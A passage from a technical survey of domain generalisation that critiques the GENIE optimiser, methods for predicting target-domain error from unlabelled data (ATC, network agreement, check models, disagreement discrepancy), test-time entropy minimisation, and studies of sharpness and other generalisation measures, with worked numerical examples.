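Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, turned the ratio into an optimiser, GENIE. It leaves the training loss unchanged and acts through *preconditioning*, which means multiplying each parameter's gradient by its own factor before the step. Their factor is

$$p_j = \frac{r_j + 1/n}{\mathbb E[g_j^2]},$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient over the training set. Since $\mathbb E[g_j^2] = \bar g_j^2 + \rho_j^2/n$, this simplifies to $1/\rho_j^2$. Parameters with noisy gradients therefore take smaller steps.

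Suppose there are 100 examples and two parameters. The first has an average gradient of 1 and a variance of 100, and the second has an average gradient of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01, so their signal-to-noise ratios are 0.01 and 1. Ordinary gradient descent mostly updates the first parameter, and the overall ratio is 0.50. Multiplying the updates to the first and second parameters by 0.01 and 100, respectively, raises the overall ratio to 0.98.

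This equalises each parameter's contribution to the shortfall, the part of the fall in training loss that does not carry over. The parameters' separate ratios stay at 0.50 and 0.99, because scaling a parameter's step changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. Updating only the second parameter would give a higher overall ratio, 0.99. Cho and colleagues prove that GENIE has the highest ratio only under additional assumptions, such as equal weights for all parameters in the rival method. The preference for balance comes from their separate conjecture that a uniform ratio across parameters indicates better generalisation, which they test only through GENIE's results.

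In practice, each update works as follows:

1. Keep running averages $m$ and $v$ of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and estimate the variance as $\sigma^2 = v - m^2$.
2. Multiply $m$ by $(m^2/v)\tanh(1/\sigma^2)$. The tanh function keeps the factor from growing without limit when the variance is small.
3. Add random noise in proportion to $1 - \tanh(1/\sigma^2)$.
4. Set a random selection of the components to zero and take the step.

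The noise is meant to encourage exploration, and the random mask is meant to reduce overfitting. Under the formula, parameters with high variance receive more noise, although Cho and colleagues write that they receive less. At a variance of 10 the noise has 90% of its full size, and at a variance of 0.1 it almost disappears.

GENIE needs no domain labels and works with a single source domain, but it uses little information about how domains differ. If every batch contains the same number of images from each domain, a constant disagreement between the domains does not increase the variance that GENIE estimates.

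### GENIE's results

Cho and colleagues compared GENIE with nine other optimisers, all with a pretrained ResNet-50 and settings chosen on source data. The table shows a selection, including FAD, which seeks flat minima.

| Dataset | SGD | Adam | SAM | FAD | GENIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 79.9 | 84.2 | 85.3 | 88.2 | 87.8 |
| VLCS | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.2 | 78.9 | 80.7 |
| OfficeHome | 68.5 | 67.6 | 68.0 | 69.2 | 69.7 |
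| TerraIncognita | 44.9 | 44.4 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 52.0 |
| DomainNet | 43.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 44.4 | 44.1 |
| Average | 62.9 | 63.3 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 66.9 |

The headline gain of 5.69% over Adam is relative, equal to 3.6 percentage points. GENIE leads FAD by 1.6 points, but about four-fifths of that lead comes from TerraIncognita. The average lead on the other four datasets is 0.4 points.

The baselines weaken the comparison. All the figures except GENIE's come from the FAD paper, which used the same protocol. For TerraIncognita, Cho and colleagues also list results for plain training from the original test suite, 46.1% in one table and 47.8% in another. Both are higher than every rival optimiser's result. GENIE's 52.0% is still well ahead of both, but by less than its 7.6-point lead over Adam. The tables do not include Fish, Fishr or Hessian alignment, the methods most closely related to GENIE.

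Cho and colleagues ran SGD, Adam and SAM themselves on three datasets, for up to 15,000 steps. After 5,000 steps, GENIE led SAM by 6.0 points on PACS, 1.9 on VLCS and 0.6 on OfficeHome. After 15,000 steps, its lead had shrunk to 2.8 points on PACS and 0.9 on VLCS, and SAM was 0.9 points ahead on OfficeHome. GENIE therefore seems to reach good accuracy in fewer steps, which is useful, but part of its lead at 5,000 steps reflects that speed rather than higher final accuracy. The claim that it also takes less computing time than SGD is hard to explain, since GENIE performs all of SGD's computations and more.

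With only one source domain, GENIE averaged 58.5% over four datasets, compared with 52.6% for SAM and 51.2% for Adam. This gain is larger than with several source domains, which is plausible for a method that reduces gradient noise.

The ablation covers only PACS.

| Preconditioning | Noise | Mask | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 84.2 |
| Yes | No | No | 87.4 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 85.0 |
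| Yes | No | Yes | 85.1 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 88.4 |

Preconditioning alone accounts for 3.2 of the 4.2 points. Adding just the noise or just the mask loses more than 2 points, but adding both gains 1. Cho and colleagues don't explain this, and it may be partly chance, since the full method scored 87.8% in the main comparison and 88.4% here. The first row repeats the Adam figures from the FAD paper for all four domains, so it isn't a matched control.

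Cho and colleagues also tracked the one-step ratio during training on VLCS. GENIE's ratio was closest to 1, as intended. SAM had worse ratios even though it was more accurate than SGD and Adam on unseen VLCS domains in their runs. They conclude that sharpness and the ratio measure different things. The result also shows that a higher ratio does not reliably mean higher accuracy on a new domain.

### Features that mislead in every source domain

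All of these methods can fail if a misleading feature works equally well in every source domain. Suppose two source hospitals use a portable scanner for their sickest patients, and the scanner leaves a mark on the image. The mark matches the pneumonia diagnosis in 90% of images at both hospitals, while a shadow on the lung matches it in 75% of images at every hospital.

Suppose a logistic model has one weight for the mark and one for the shadow, both starting at zero, with features and labels coded as −1 or 1. At both hospitals, the gradient is −0.40 for the mark and −0.25 for the shadow. The mark contributes 0.16 to the inner product and the shadow 0.06, so MLDG and Fish reward reliance on the mark more. The losses, gradient variances and Hessians can also be identical at the two hospitals, in which case V-REx, Fishr and Hessian alignment impose no penalty. At a third hospital, where the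 mark matches the diagnosis in only 10% of images, the mark's gradient is +0.40. The inner product with the source gradient is then about −0.10, so the update that helped both source hospitals raises the loss at the third.

GENIE's theoretical factor makes this worse. The mark's gradient has a variance of 0.09 and the shadow's 0.19, so the mark's gradient is both larger and more reliable. Ordinary gradient descent initially changes the mark's weight 1.6 times as much as the shadow's, and preconditioning by $1/\rho_j^2$ raises that ratio to 3.3. An earlier method, from 2023, does the opposite and randomly suppresses updates to parameters with a high signal-to-noise ratio. This might limit the mark's weight, but it would also limit the weight of a genuine symptom that predicted the diagnosis equally well.

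Coloured MNIST is a milder case, because colour matches the label in 90% of images in one source domain and 80% in the other. In the same logistic model, the gradients for colour are −0.40 and −0.30. Their inner product is 0.12, still about twice that for shape, so agreement in direction favours colour. But the variances of the colour gradients differ between the domains (0.09 and 0.16), while those for shape are equal, so Fishr has a difference to penalise. Ramé and colleagues' results fit this account. With settings chosen on the target domain, plain training scored 57.8% on Coloured MNIST in the test suite, Fish 61.8% and Fishr 68.8%.

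*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) proves that a model whose predictions rest on a stable causal relation has the same gradients in every domain of a certain family. Matching gradients encourages such predictions but does not guarantee them. In the hospital example, more images from the same two hospitals would make the gradients agree even more closely. Revealing the problem would require a source hospital that used the portable scanner differently.

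## Training on error predicted from unlabelled target data

Unlabelled X-rays from the target hospital can sometimes expose a misleading feature that all the source hospitals share and that comparisons among them therefore cannot reveal. A trained network may be less confident on the target X-rays, or similar networks may start to make different predictions. Several methods use these signs to predict target error directly. Researchers developed most of them to evaluate finished networks, but any such prediction could in principle also serve as the gap estimate $\hat G$.

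### Average thresholded confidence

A classifier gives each class a probability, and the highest of these is its *confidence*. The simplest prediction takes the average confidence on target images as the target accuracy, but networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar data. *Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled source images that training did not use.
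2. Find the threshold at which the share of these images with lower confidence equals the error rate.
3. Predict the target error as the share of unlabelled target images below the same threshold.

If a network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 held-out source images, the threshold lies just above the 100 lowest confidences, say at 0.7. If 30% of target images have confidence below 0.7, the predicted target error is 30%. The 100 least confident source images need not be the misclassified ones, since only the number of images below the threshold has to match the number of errors.

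ATC assumes that this threshold would also make the counts match on the target. Garg and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which one feature always indicates the correct class, another correlates with the class, and only that correlation changes. If the range of the reliable feature also shrinks, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

On new photographs for the ImageNet classes, ATC's predictions were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. Both figures use confidences recalibrated on source data, and ATC measured confidence by entropy. The predictions were much worse when the target contained new subtypes of each class. On one such dataset, ATC was off by 18 points and average confidence by 30.

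### Agreement between separately trained networks

Another method trains two networks on the same data with different random choices and predicts the target error as the share of target images on which the networks disagree.

Suppose that, for a certain kind of X-ray, 80% of the networks that training could produce predict pneumonia. Two networks chosen at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If 80% of these patients have pneumonia, a randomly chosen network is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. If only half of them have it, the error rate is 50% but the disagreement rate is still 32%. The method therefore assumes that the proportions of the networks' predictions match the true proportions of the labels. In the earlier PAC-Bayes formula, average error is half the disagreement rate plus the share of images on which both networks are wrong, so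 the disagreement rate equals the average error only if these two parts are equal.

In Garg and colleagues' tests, estimates based on agreement were off by 6 points on the new ImageNet photographs, but by 18 on Amazon reviews and 24 on digits. This method also requires twice as much training.

### Domain-invariant check models

*Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka, 2020) replaces the missing target labels with predictions from *check models*, which are networks trained with a domain-adversarial penalty. If a check model classifies 95% of target images correctly and disagrees with the network under test on 30% of them, the network's error must lie between 25% and 35%.

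Without target labels, nobody knows which check models are accurate. Chuang and colleagues therefore look for the check model $h'$ that disagrees most with the network $h$, as long as it still does well on the source and its features match across domains. They maximise

$$\Pr\nolimits_T(h' \ne h) - \lambda\bigl(\mathrm{err}_S(h') + \alpha\,d(h')\bigr),$$

where $d(h')$ is the distance between the check model's source and target features. The procedure has three steps:

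1. Train the check model in the usual domain-adversarial way.
2. Continue training it to increase the disagreement.
3. Return the highest disagreement from any pass through the data after which source error plus weighted distance stayed below a set limit.

Chuang and colleagues prove that the predicted error is off by at most the highest target error of any eligible check model. If every eligible model errs on at most 5% of target images, the prediction is within 5 percentage points of the true error. But in Zhao and colleagues' example, a classifier with no source errors and perfectly matched features mislabels every target input. That classifier would also be eligible, which would raise the bound to 100 percentage points. Chuang and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting the complexity of the feature extractor. In their own two-dimensional example, a flexible extractor can minimise the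 training objective and still misclassify the whole target, while the best linear extractor has a low target error.

They tested the method on ordinary networks with 12 pairs of digit datasets and 6 pairs of office-object datasets. The predictions were off by an average of 7.3 points on the digit pairs and 3.4 on the office-object pairs, compared with 40.6 and 10.6 for a method based on the fall in confidence. Ben-David and colleagues' bound, without the joint error, was off by 45.0 and 28.1.

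### Choosing among trained networks

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten predictors using 1,444 trained networks and 29 shifted datasets. For each dataset, they ranked the networks by predicted and by actual performance and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed. They counted a predictor as effective if the correlation was above 0.7. They left out predictors that require training additional models, so the comparison does not cover check models.

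The table shows three of the stronger predictors. Agreement here uses a pool of networks instead of one pair. Neighbourhood invariance measures how often a network gives the same answer on slightly altered copies of an image.

| Dataset | ATC | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | Effective predictors, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 9 |
| OfficeHome | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 5 |
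| PACS | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 5 |
| DomainNet | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 2 |
| VLCS | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 1 |
| TerraIncognita | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.19 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0 |

The predictors work well on artificial corruptions, which most earlier studies used, but much less reliably on other shifts. Even the one "ineffective" predictor on CIFAR-10-C had a correlation of −0.83, so reversing its ranking would make it useful there. The best predictor also varies by dataset, with agreement beating ATC on PACS and VLCS but doing much worse on DomainNet, and without target labels it is hard to know which to trust.

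Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence explains the poor results on Waterbirds and CelebA. Networks that have learned to associate blond hair with women confidently classify blond men as not blond. The predictors did much better when Yu and colleagues tested them on one PACS class at a time. This also restricts the target to a subgroup, but it involves no strong misleading correlation.

The hospitals with the portable scanner show how large the error can be. The scanner's mark matches the diagnosis in 90% of source images, and the lung shadow matches it in 75%. If half the patients are ill, the features are independent given the diagnosis, and a network weighs them optimally for the source, the network always follows the mark. Its confidence is 96% when the shadow agrees with the mark and 75% when it doesn't. The less confident cases make up 30% of source images, so ATC has to count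 a third of them as errors to match the source error of 10%. At the third hospital, where the mark matches only 10% of diagnoses, the less confident cases rise to 70%. ATC therefore predicts an error of 23%, but the actual error is 90%.

High correlations can also overstate how useful a predictor is for picking the best network. On one split of NICO++, a set of photographs with varied backgrounds, ATC's correlation was 0.95 over all networks but 0.46 among those it ranked highest. On that split, ATC would reliably reject the bad networks but be less useful for choosing among the good ones.

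### Stopping and tuning

Predicted error can also guide training without supplying gradients. Chuang and colleagues used it to decide where in a domain-adversarial network the feature extractor should end and the label predictor begin. With the total number of layers fixed, this choice changed target error by up to 19.5% when the source was MNIST and the target was MNIST-M, a modified version of the same digits. For each division, they searched for the largest disagreement between any eligible network with that division and a second set of check models. They then chose the division where this disagreement was smallest. This method accurately identified the best division, and the result depended little on the design of the second set.

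They also used predicted error to decide when to stop training. Predicted error tracked actual target error closely in both of their experiments and almost matched it on MNIST-M. This is encouraging, though the evidence comes from small networks and a few standard datasets. A later method, AETTA, uses disagreement between predictions under dropout to estimate the accuracy of networks that keep adapting after deployment, according to *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024).

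Choosing a stopping point means comparing perhaps a hundred versions of one network, so an underestimate matters only if it occurs in one of them. Gradient descent on predicted error searches through millions of weights and is therefore far more likely to reach the kind of underestimate that Streeter's slack formula describes. Confidence-based predictors are especially vulnerable to this.

### How a perfect prediction can be worthless

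A network computes its probabilities from raw scores, one for each class. Multiplying all the scores by 10 leaves the highest one highest, so no predicted label changes, but confidence rises. The table shows three target images in a two-class problem.

| Lead of the top score | Confidence | Confidence with scores multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 2.0 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

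With a fixed threshold of 0.7, ATC predicts an accuracy of 33% before the multiplication and 100% after it. The actual accuracy is the same in both cases, and could be zero. A large enough factor raises the predicted accuracy to 100% for any finite set of images and any number of classes, because it brings every confidence close to 1 unless two classes tie exactly for the highest score.

Recomputing the threshold on the source after each change helps only partly. In a two-class problem, multiplying all the scores by the same factor preserves the order of the confidences, so the new threshold restores the prediction of 33%. But if the second hospital prints its name on every X-ray, training could increase the scores only on images with that name. The source confidences and the threshold would then stay the same, but the predicted target accuracy would rise to 100%.

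Training two networks to agree on target images has a similar weakness, because both can learn to classify every target patient as ill. Their disagreement is then zero, but their error rate equals the share of target patients who are healthy.

### Entropy minimisation at test time

ATC also has a technical problem as an objective. It counts images below a threshold, and a small change in the weights usually leaves that count unchanged, so its gradient is almost always zero. *Entropy* provides a smooth measure of uncertainty instead. For an image with class probabilities $p_c$, it is

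$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c.$$

The entropy of a prediction over two classes is 0.69 if both have probability 0.5 and 0.06 if one has probability 0.99. *Tent* (2020) introduced a method that minimises the average entropy of a trained network's predictions on each batch of test images. The method updates only the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers, and it needs neither source data nor target labels. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) calls Tent pioneering work and lists several methods that followed it. Entropy minimisation is thus a practical method related to training on predicted error, although entropy is not an estimate of the error rate.

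The gradient shows both why it can help and how it can fail. In a two-class problem, let $m$ be the score of the first class minus the score of the second, and $p$ the probability of the first class. Then

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial m} = -m\,p(1-p).$$

Lowering the entropy of the model's prediction for a single image always strengthens the current answer. Predicted labels change only because the model uses the same parameters for every image, so training on a confident prediction can change an uncertain one. This helps if the confident predictions are mostly right and the images with uncertain predictions resemble those with confident ones.

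But suppose two images have score differences of 1 and −0.2, and training can only add the same shift to both. Increasing the shift initially lowers the first image's entropy at a rate of 0.20 and raises the second's at a rate of 0.05. Training therefore increases the shift until the second image changes class, after which further increases lower both entropies. Both approach zero with the two images in the first class, whatever their true labels. In the same way, a network's predictions can *collapse* onto one or a few classes across a whole dataset. The objective does not penalise this, because a network that puts every image in one class with certainty has the lowest possible entropy.

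*Tent* claims that its objective, unlike other self-supervised tasks, does not need limits on the updates. Later work casts doubt on this. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* reports that adapting on high-entropy images can reduce performance and that errors can accumulate during adaptation. One later method, EATA, therefore updates only on low-entropy images. Another, SAR, looks for weights at which the entropy is both low and flat, much as SAM does with the training loss.

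Some alternatives also reward variety. One is the *nuclear norm*, the sum of the singular values of a batch's table of predicted probabilities. For four images and two classes, it is 1.41 if every probability is 0.5, 2 if the network assigns all four images to one class with certainty, and 2.83 if it assigns two to each class with certainty. Maximising the norm discourages collapse, but swapping the two classes would make every correct answer wrong without changing the norm. The 2023 survey lists it as an objective for adaptation, and Yu and colleagues tested it as a predictor. Its rank correlation was 0.93 on CIFAR-10-C and −0.04 on VLCS, so on some shifts a higher value does not indicate a better network.

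### Disagreement discrepancy

Multiplying a classifier's scores cannot lower an estimate that depends only on its predicted labels. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, base such an estimate on the worst plausible labelling of the target. Their *disagreement discrepancy*, $\Delta(h,h')$, is the share of target images on which classifiers $h$ and $h'$ disagree, minus the share of source images on which they do. Zhang and colleagues' disparity discrepancy maximises the same quantity.

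If $h'$ gave the true labels, this would be exactly the rise in error from source to target. Since the true labels are unknown, Rosenfeld and Garg train a *critic* to agree with $h$ on source images and disagree with it on target images. If the discrepancy for the true labels is no larger than the critic's, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\mathrm{err}_T(h) \le \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(h) + \hat\Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_S + 4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}},$$

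where hats mark measurements on held-out samples of $n_S$ source and $n_T$ target images. In the earlier example for the disparity discrepancy, the source error was 5% and the discrepancy 0.28. With 10,000 images from each domain and $\delta = 0.01$, the sampling term is 3.4 points, so the target error is at most 36.4%.

Rosenfeld and Garg allow only critics that are linear functions of the trained network's features or output scores, which avoids the extreme values that Zhang and colleagues' margin version reached. In their bound, the condition on the true labels replaces the joint error. They acknowledge that, apart from sampling terms, this condition is equivalent to the bound, so confidence in the bound has to come mainly from experiments.

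They tested it on 11 image datasets. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the actual error did not exceed the predicted error. The domain-adversarial networks used DANN or CDAN.

| Predictor | Average error, other networks | Coverage, other networks | Average error, domain-adversarial | Coverage, domain-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% | 8.4 | 18% |
| Discrepancy, critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
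| Discrepancy, critic on output scores | 15.0 | 99% | 9.4 | 75% |

ATC's estimates are closer to the true error on average, but they are usually too low. The discrepancy bounds are more cautious, so they are better suited to deciding whether a network is safe to use. Chuang and colleagues' check models use a similar idea, but Rosenfeld and Garg object that these models need many tuned settings and too much computation for modern networks.

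The drop in coverage from 99% to 75% is direct evidence that coverage can fall when training acts on the estimate. A critic with a discrepancy of 0.28 also gives a domain classifier that is right 64% of the time, so making the domains harder to tell apart limits how large a critic's discrepancy can be. It does not limit the rise in true error in the same way, because the true labels need not follow any simple function of the features. Training can therefore reduce the predicted error more than the true error.

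An error estimate that has become less reliable can still be a useful training penalty, as Zhang and colleagues' gains with the margin version showed. Those gains are stronger evidence for using gradients from predicted disagreement than any available for ATC, but they do not show that the predicted value after training reliably estimates target error.

The critic's training can also make the prediction too low. Disagreement is a count, so the critic must minimise a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that minimising existing substitutes can fail to maximise the true discrepancy. An unrestricted critic should disagree wherever an image is more common in the target than in the source. With ten classes, however, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss makes the best critic disagree only where the image is at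 least 1.8 times as common. Marchant and colleagues' corrected loss found a larger discrepancy in almost 80% of their tests. They also cite a 2025 paper by Mishra and Liu that reported unstable training with the earlier loss.

Marchant and colleagues describe D-BAT, a training method that uses disagreement in the opposite way. It trains a second network to match the source labels while disagreeing with the first network on unlabelled images from elsewhere, which can reduce reliance on misleading features. In the scanner example, a second network that followed the lung shadow would disagree with the first on 70% of images at the third hospital. It would be right on 75% of the hospital's images, against 10% for the first network, but choosing the second network would still require some evidence about the target's labels.

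## How well the estimates predict loss on shifted data

Once target labels are available, researchers can test a gap estimate by training many networks, computing the estimate for each, and checking whether networks with higher estimates have larger gaps. They call these estimates *generalisation measures*. Many of them, such as norms and sharpness, are not in units of loss, so most studies check only whether they rank the networks correctly by gap.

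### Ranking networks by a measure

The usual score is *Kendall's τ*. For every pair of networks, check whether the one with the higher measure also has the larger gap. Then

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Suppose three networks have measures of 1, 2 and 3 and gaps of 10, 30 and 20 percentage points. Two pairs are in the right order and one is not, so τ is 0.33. τ is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random guessing.

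A measure can score well just by tracking one hyperparameter. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained networks of different depths, and the deeper ones had smaller gaps. An imaginary measure that ranked networks by depth, and those of equal depth at random, would have had a τ of 0.362. They therefore added a second score, Ψ, which compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter, such as the learning rate. It averages τ over all settings of the other hyperparameters, and then over the hyperparameters. The imaginary depth measure has a Ψ of 0.11.

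Their main experiment trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven hyperparameters with three values each, and stopped training each network when its training loss reached 0.01. Without this common stopping point, the training loss alone would have predicted the gap. The table shows some of the roughly 40 measures. The path norm combines the products of the weights along every path through the network, and the spectral bound multiplies together the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input.

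| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Distance from the initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

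Sharpness predicts loss on shifted data well, and its best version has a slightly higher Ψ than the true gap with a little noise added. If there are no ties, a Ψ of 0.516 means that about 76% of the compared pairs are in the right order. The spectral bound gets only 28% right, so reversing its ranking would make it more useful.

The scores behind these averages differ widely. The worst-case sharpness bound scored 0.716 when only the learning rate varied, but −0.359 when only the dropout rate did.

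Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to averaging for this reason. For each pair of settings that differ in one hyperparameter, they train ten networks with each setting and compute the *sign error*, the share of pairs that the measure puts in the wrong order. They discard comparisons in which the difference between the gaps could be due to chance. They score each measure by its sign error on the worst pair of settings.

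Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 measures in this way, with 1.6 million comparisons on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. Every measure had at least one pair of settings where it was wrong every time. Most measures did well when the size of the training set changed but poorly when depth changed. Changes in width hardly affected the gap, so only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons passed the noise filter. Sharpness measures handled changes in the learning rate best in the first study, but norm-based measures did in the second. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that the two studies used different pools of networks, which differed, for example, in their use of dropout.

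Some measures had low sign errors in 90% of the settings, which could be good enough for choosing between a few finished networks. A penalty has to meet a higher standard, as Streeter's slack formula shows, so one failure among so many settings can be reason enough to reject a measure.

### Corrupted and perturbed images

Both studies used test images from the source domain. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* repeats the ranking and sign-error tests on shifted images. The researchers trained three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10: a small three-layer network, a 32-layer residual network, and Network in Network, which the 2019 study had also used as the basis for its design. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P, which consists of short sequences of gradually perturbed images. For CIFAR-10-P, the main correlation runs used only Gaussian noise at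 one strength.

Every measure was computed from source data before the shifted tests. The table gives the average Ψ for two families of measures. Calibration measures compare a network's confidence with its accuracy on the source training images.

| Architecture | Sharpness, clean images | Sharpness, CIFAR-10-C | Calibration, clean images | Calibration, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | 0.054 | 0.034 | −0.005 | 0.044 |
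| Residual network | 0.126 | 0.101 | 0.062 | 0.092 |
| Network in Network | −0.016 | 0.172 | −0.016 | 0.355 |

For Network in Network, the calibration measures did not predict the gap on clean images, but they ordered about 68% of pairs correctly on corrupted ones, so a test on clean images alone would have missed their predictive value. For the three-layer network, they were barely better than guessing. These results are averages over whole families of measures, so they are not directly comparable with the best single measures in the 2019 study, but most of the averages are very small.

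The gap in this table is training accuracy minus accuracy on corrupted images, so it includes sampling error. Correlations were generally weaker when the researchers tried to predict only the shift part, clean test accuracy minus corrupted accuracy, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a penalty aimed at domain shift. The sign errors also depended heavily on which hyperparameter varied. For Network in Network on CIFAR-10-C, many measures were no better than chance when the learning rate varied, but much better when weight decay did.

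Correlations don't show how much someone would gain by choosing a network with a measure, so the researchers tested this directly. They sorted the trained networks into 26 *candidate sets*, each with one architecture, one hyperparameter sweep and one type of shifted data. In each set, they picked the network with the best value of the measure and computed its *normalised regret*:

$$\frac{\text{gap of the chosen network} - \text{smallest gap}}{\text{largest gap} - \text{smallest gap}}.$$

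If the gaps in a set range from 20 to 40 points and the chosen network has a gap of 25, the regret is 0.25. The next table also shows how often the chosen network was in the best fifth of its set.

| Selection by | Mean normalised regret | 95% interval | In the best fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, scaled by distance from the initial weights | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 | 58% |
| Input-gradient norm | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 | 65% |
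| Sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097–0.196 | 62% |
| Accuracy on clean validation images | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 | 58% |
| Training loss | 0.195 | 0.122–0.275 | 50% |
| Loss on clean validation images | 0.435 | 0.302–0.573 | 23% |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 | 20% |

The three leading measures are clearly better than random choice. It is uncertain whether they are better than validation accuracy, because its score of 0.178 lies inside the intervals of all three. If the gaps in a set spanned 20 points, choosing by validation accuracy would lower the expected gap by 4.3 points compared with random choice, and choosing by the best sharpness measure would lower it by another 0.9 points. The intervals may also be too narrow, since some of the 26 sets share an architecture or the same trained networks.

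Oddly, validation accuracy worked well while validation loss did no better than chance. This may be because a few very confident mistakes can raise the loss a lot without affecting accuracy much. Either way, a measure that predicts the gap in accuracy may not necessarily predict the gap in loss, which is what a penalty represents.

The input-gradient norm measures how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the pixels. This test suits the norm unusually well because corruptions such as noise are changes in the pixels. The difference between a sketch of a horse and a photograph of one is much larger than a small change in the pixels.

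The main comparison covers only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, a threshold the researchers had not specified in advance. Most findings were stable when they later varied the threshold, but some comparisons between families changed when they removed it.

They also stress that the goal was a small gap, which is not the same as high accuracy on shifted images. A network with 90% training accuracy and 70% shifted accuracy has a smaller gap than one with 100% and 75%, but it is less accurate on shifted images. The threshold happens to limit this problem. A misclassified image adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so a network with an average loss of 0.01 misclassifies at most 1.4% of its training images. In the main comparison, ranking two networks by gap can therefore contradict ranking them by shifted accuracy only if their shifted accuracies are less than 1.4 points apart.

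### Sharpness in larger networks

The earlier sharpness results come from small convolutional networks. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) studied larger networks, mainly transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches or a text as a sequence of tokens. They measured adaptive sharpness, the version used in ASAM, and made the test easier than the earlier ones by comparing only networks with the same architecture and training data.

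Sharpness still failed to predict test error among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet. The correlation was close to zero or negative, both on ordinary test images and on shifted versions of ImageNet. The study also covered CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet and the language model BERT fine-tuned to classify pairs of sentences. In several of these settings, sharper networks consistently had lower error on shifted data.

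Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness tracked training settings, such as the learning rate, better than it tracked generalisation. This is because the learning rate limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle in. In a valley with curvature $h$, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta h$, so gradient descent diverges if $h$ is above $2/\eta$. Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers this limit from 200 to 20, so training with larger learning rates tends to end in flatter places. Flatness will then seem to predict success if larger learning rates also improve accuracy, as they often do for small networks trained from scratch, and failure if they reduce it, which might happen when large steps overwrite useful pretrained features.

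The results on CIFAR-10-C don't contradict this, since a different pool of networks can produce a different correlation. But those results can't be extended to transformers or other kinds of shift. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found, in an analysis of a simple model, that the right definition of sharpness depends heavily on the data, which makes it hard to choose one for an unseen target.

### Distances between domains

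Divergence between source and target has a stronger theoretical basis than sharpness as a predictor of error on shifted data. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab tested this predictor on about 12,000 networks in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021). They trained the networks with plain empirical risk minimisation on PACS, VLCS and rotated digits, using 100 random hyperparameter settings for each choice of source domains. They used half of the target data to compute the measures and the other half to measure the error.

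Accuracy on held-out source images already predicted target accuracy well. But networks with the same source accuracy could differ considerably on the target, and Ben-David and colleagues' bound mostly could not explain the difference.

Because the experimenters had target labels, they could also check the joint error, the term that methods such as DANN leave out. It was mostly small, as the theory assumes. The bound was loose because networks often did well on a target even when a domain classifier could easily distinguish its features from those of the source. For example, the hospital name printed on every X-ray could make the domains easy to distinguish without making the network's predictions worse.

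Several measures without a comparable theory did better. Vedantam and colleagues list the entropy of the predictions, maximum mean discrepancy, quantities based on the Fisher information (roughly, how sensitive the predictions are to the weights), and the sensitivity of the outputs to the inputs. Maximum mean discrepancy is a surprising entry because it ignores the labels and the classifier, just as the divergence does. Perhaps the divergence was near its maximum for most networks and so could not distinguish between them, whereas maximum mean discrepancy keeps growing as the domains move apart. The sharpness measure in this study did not correlate well with target accuracy, according to Andriushchenko and colleagues.

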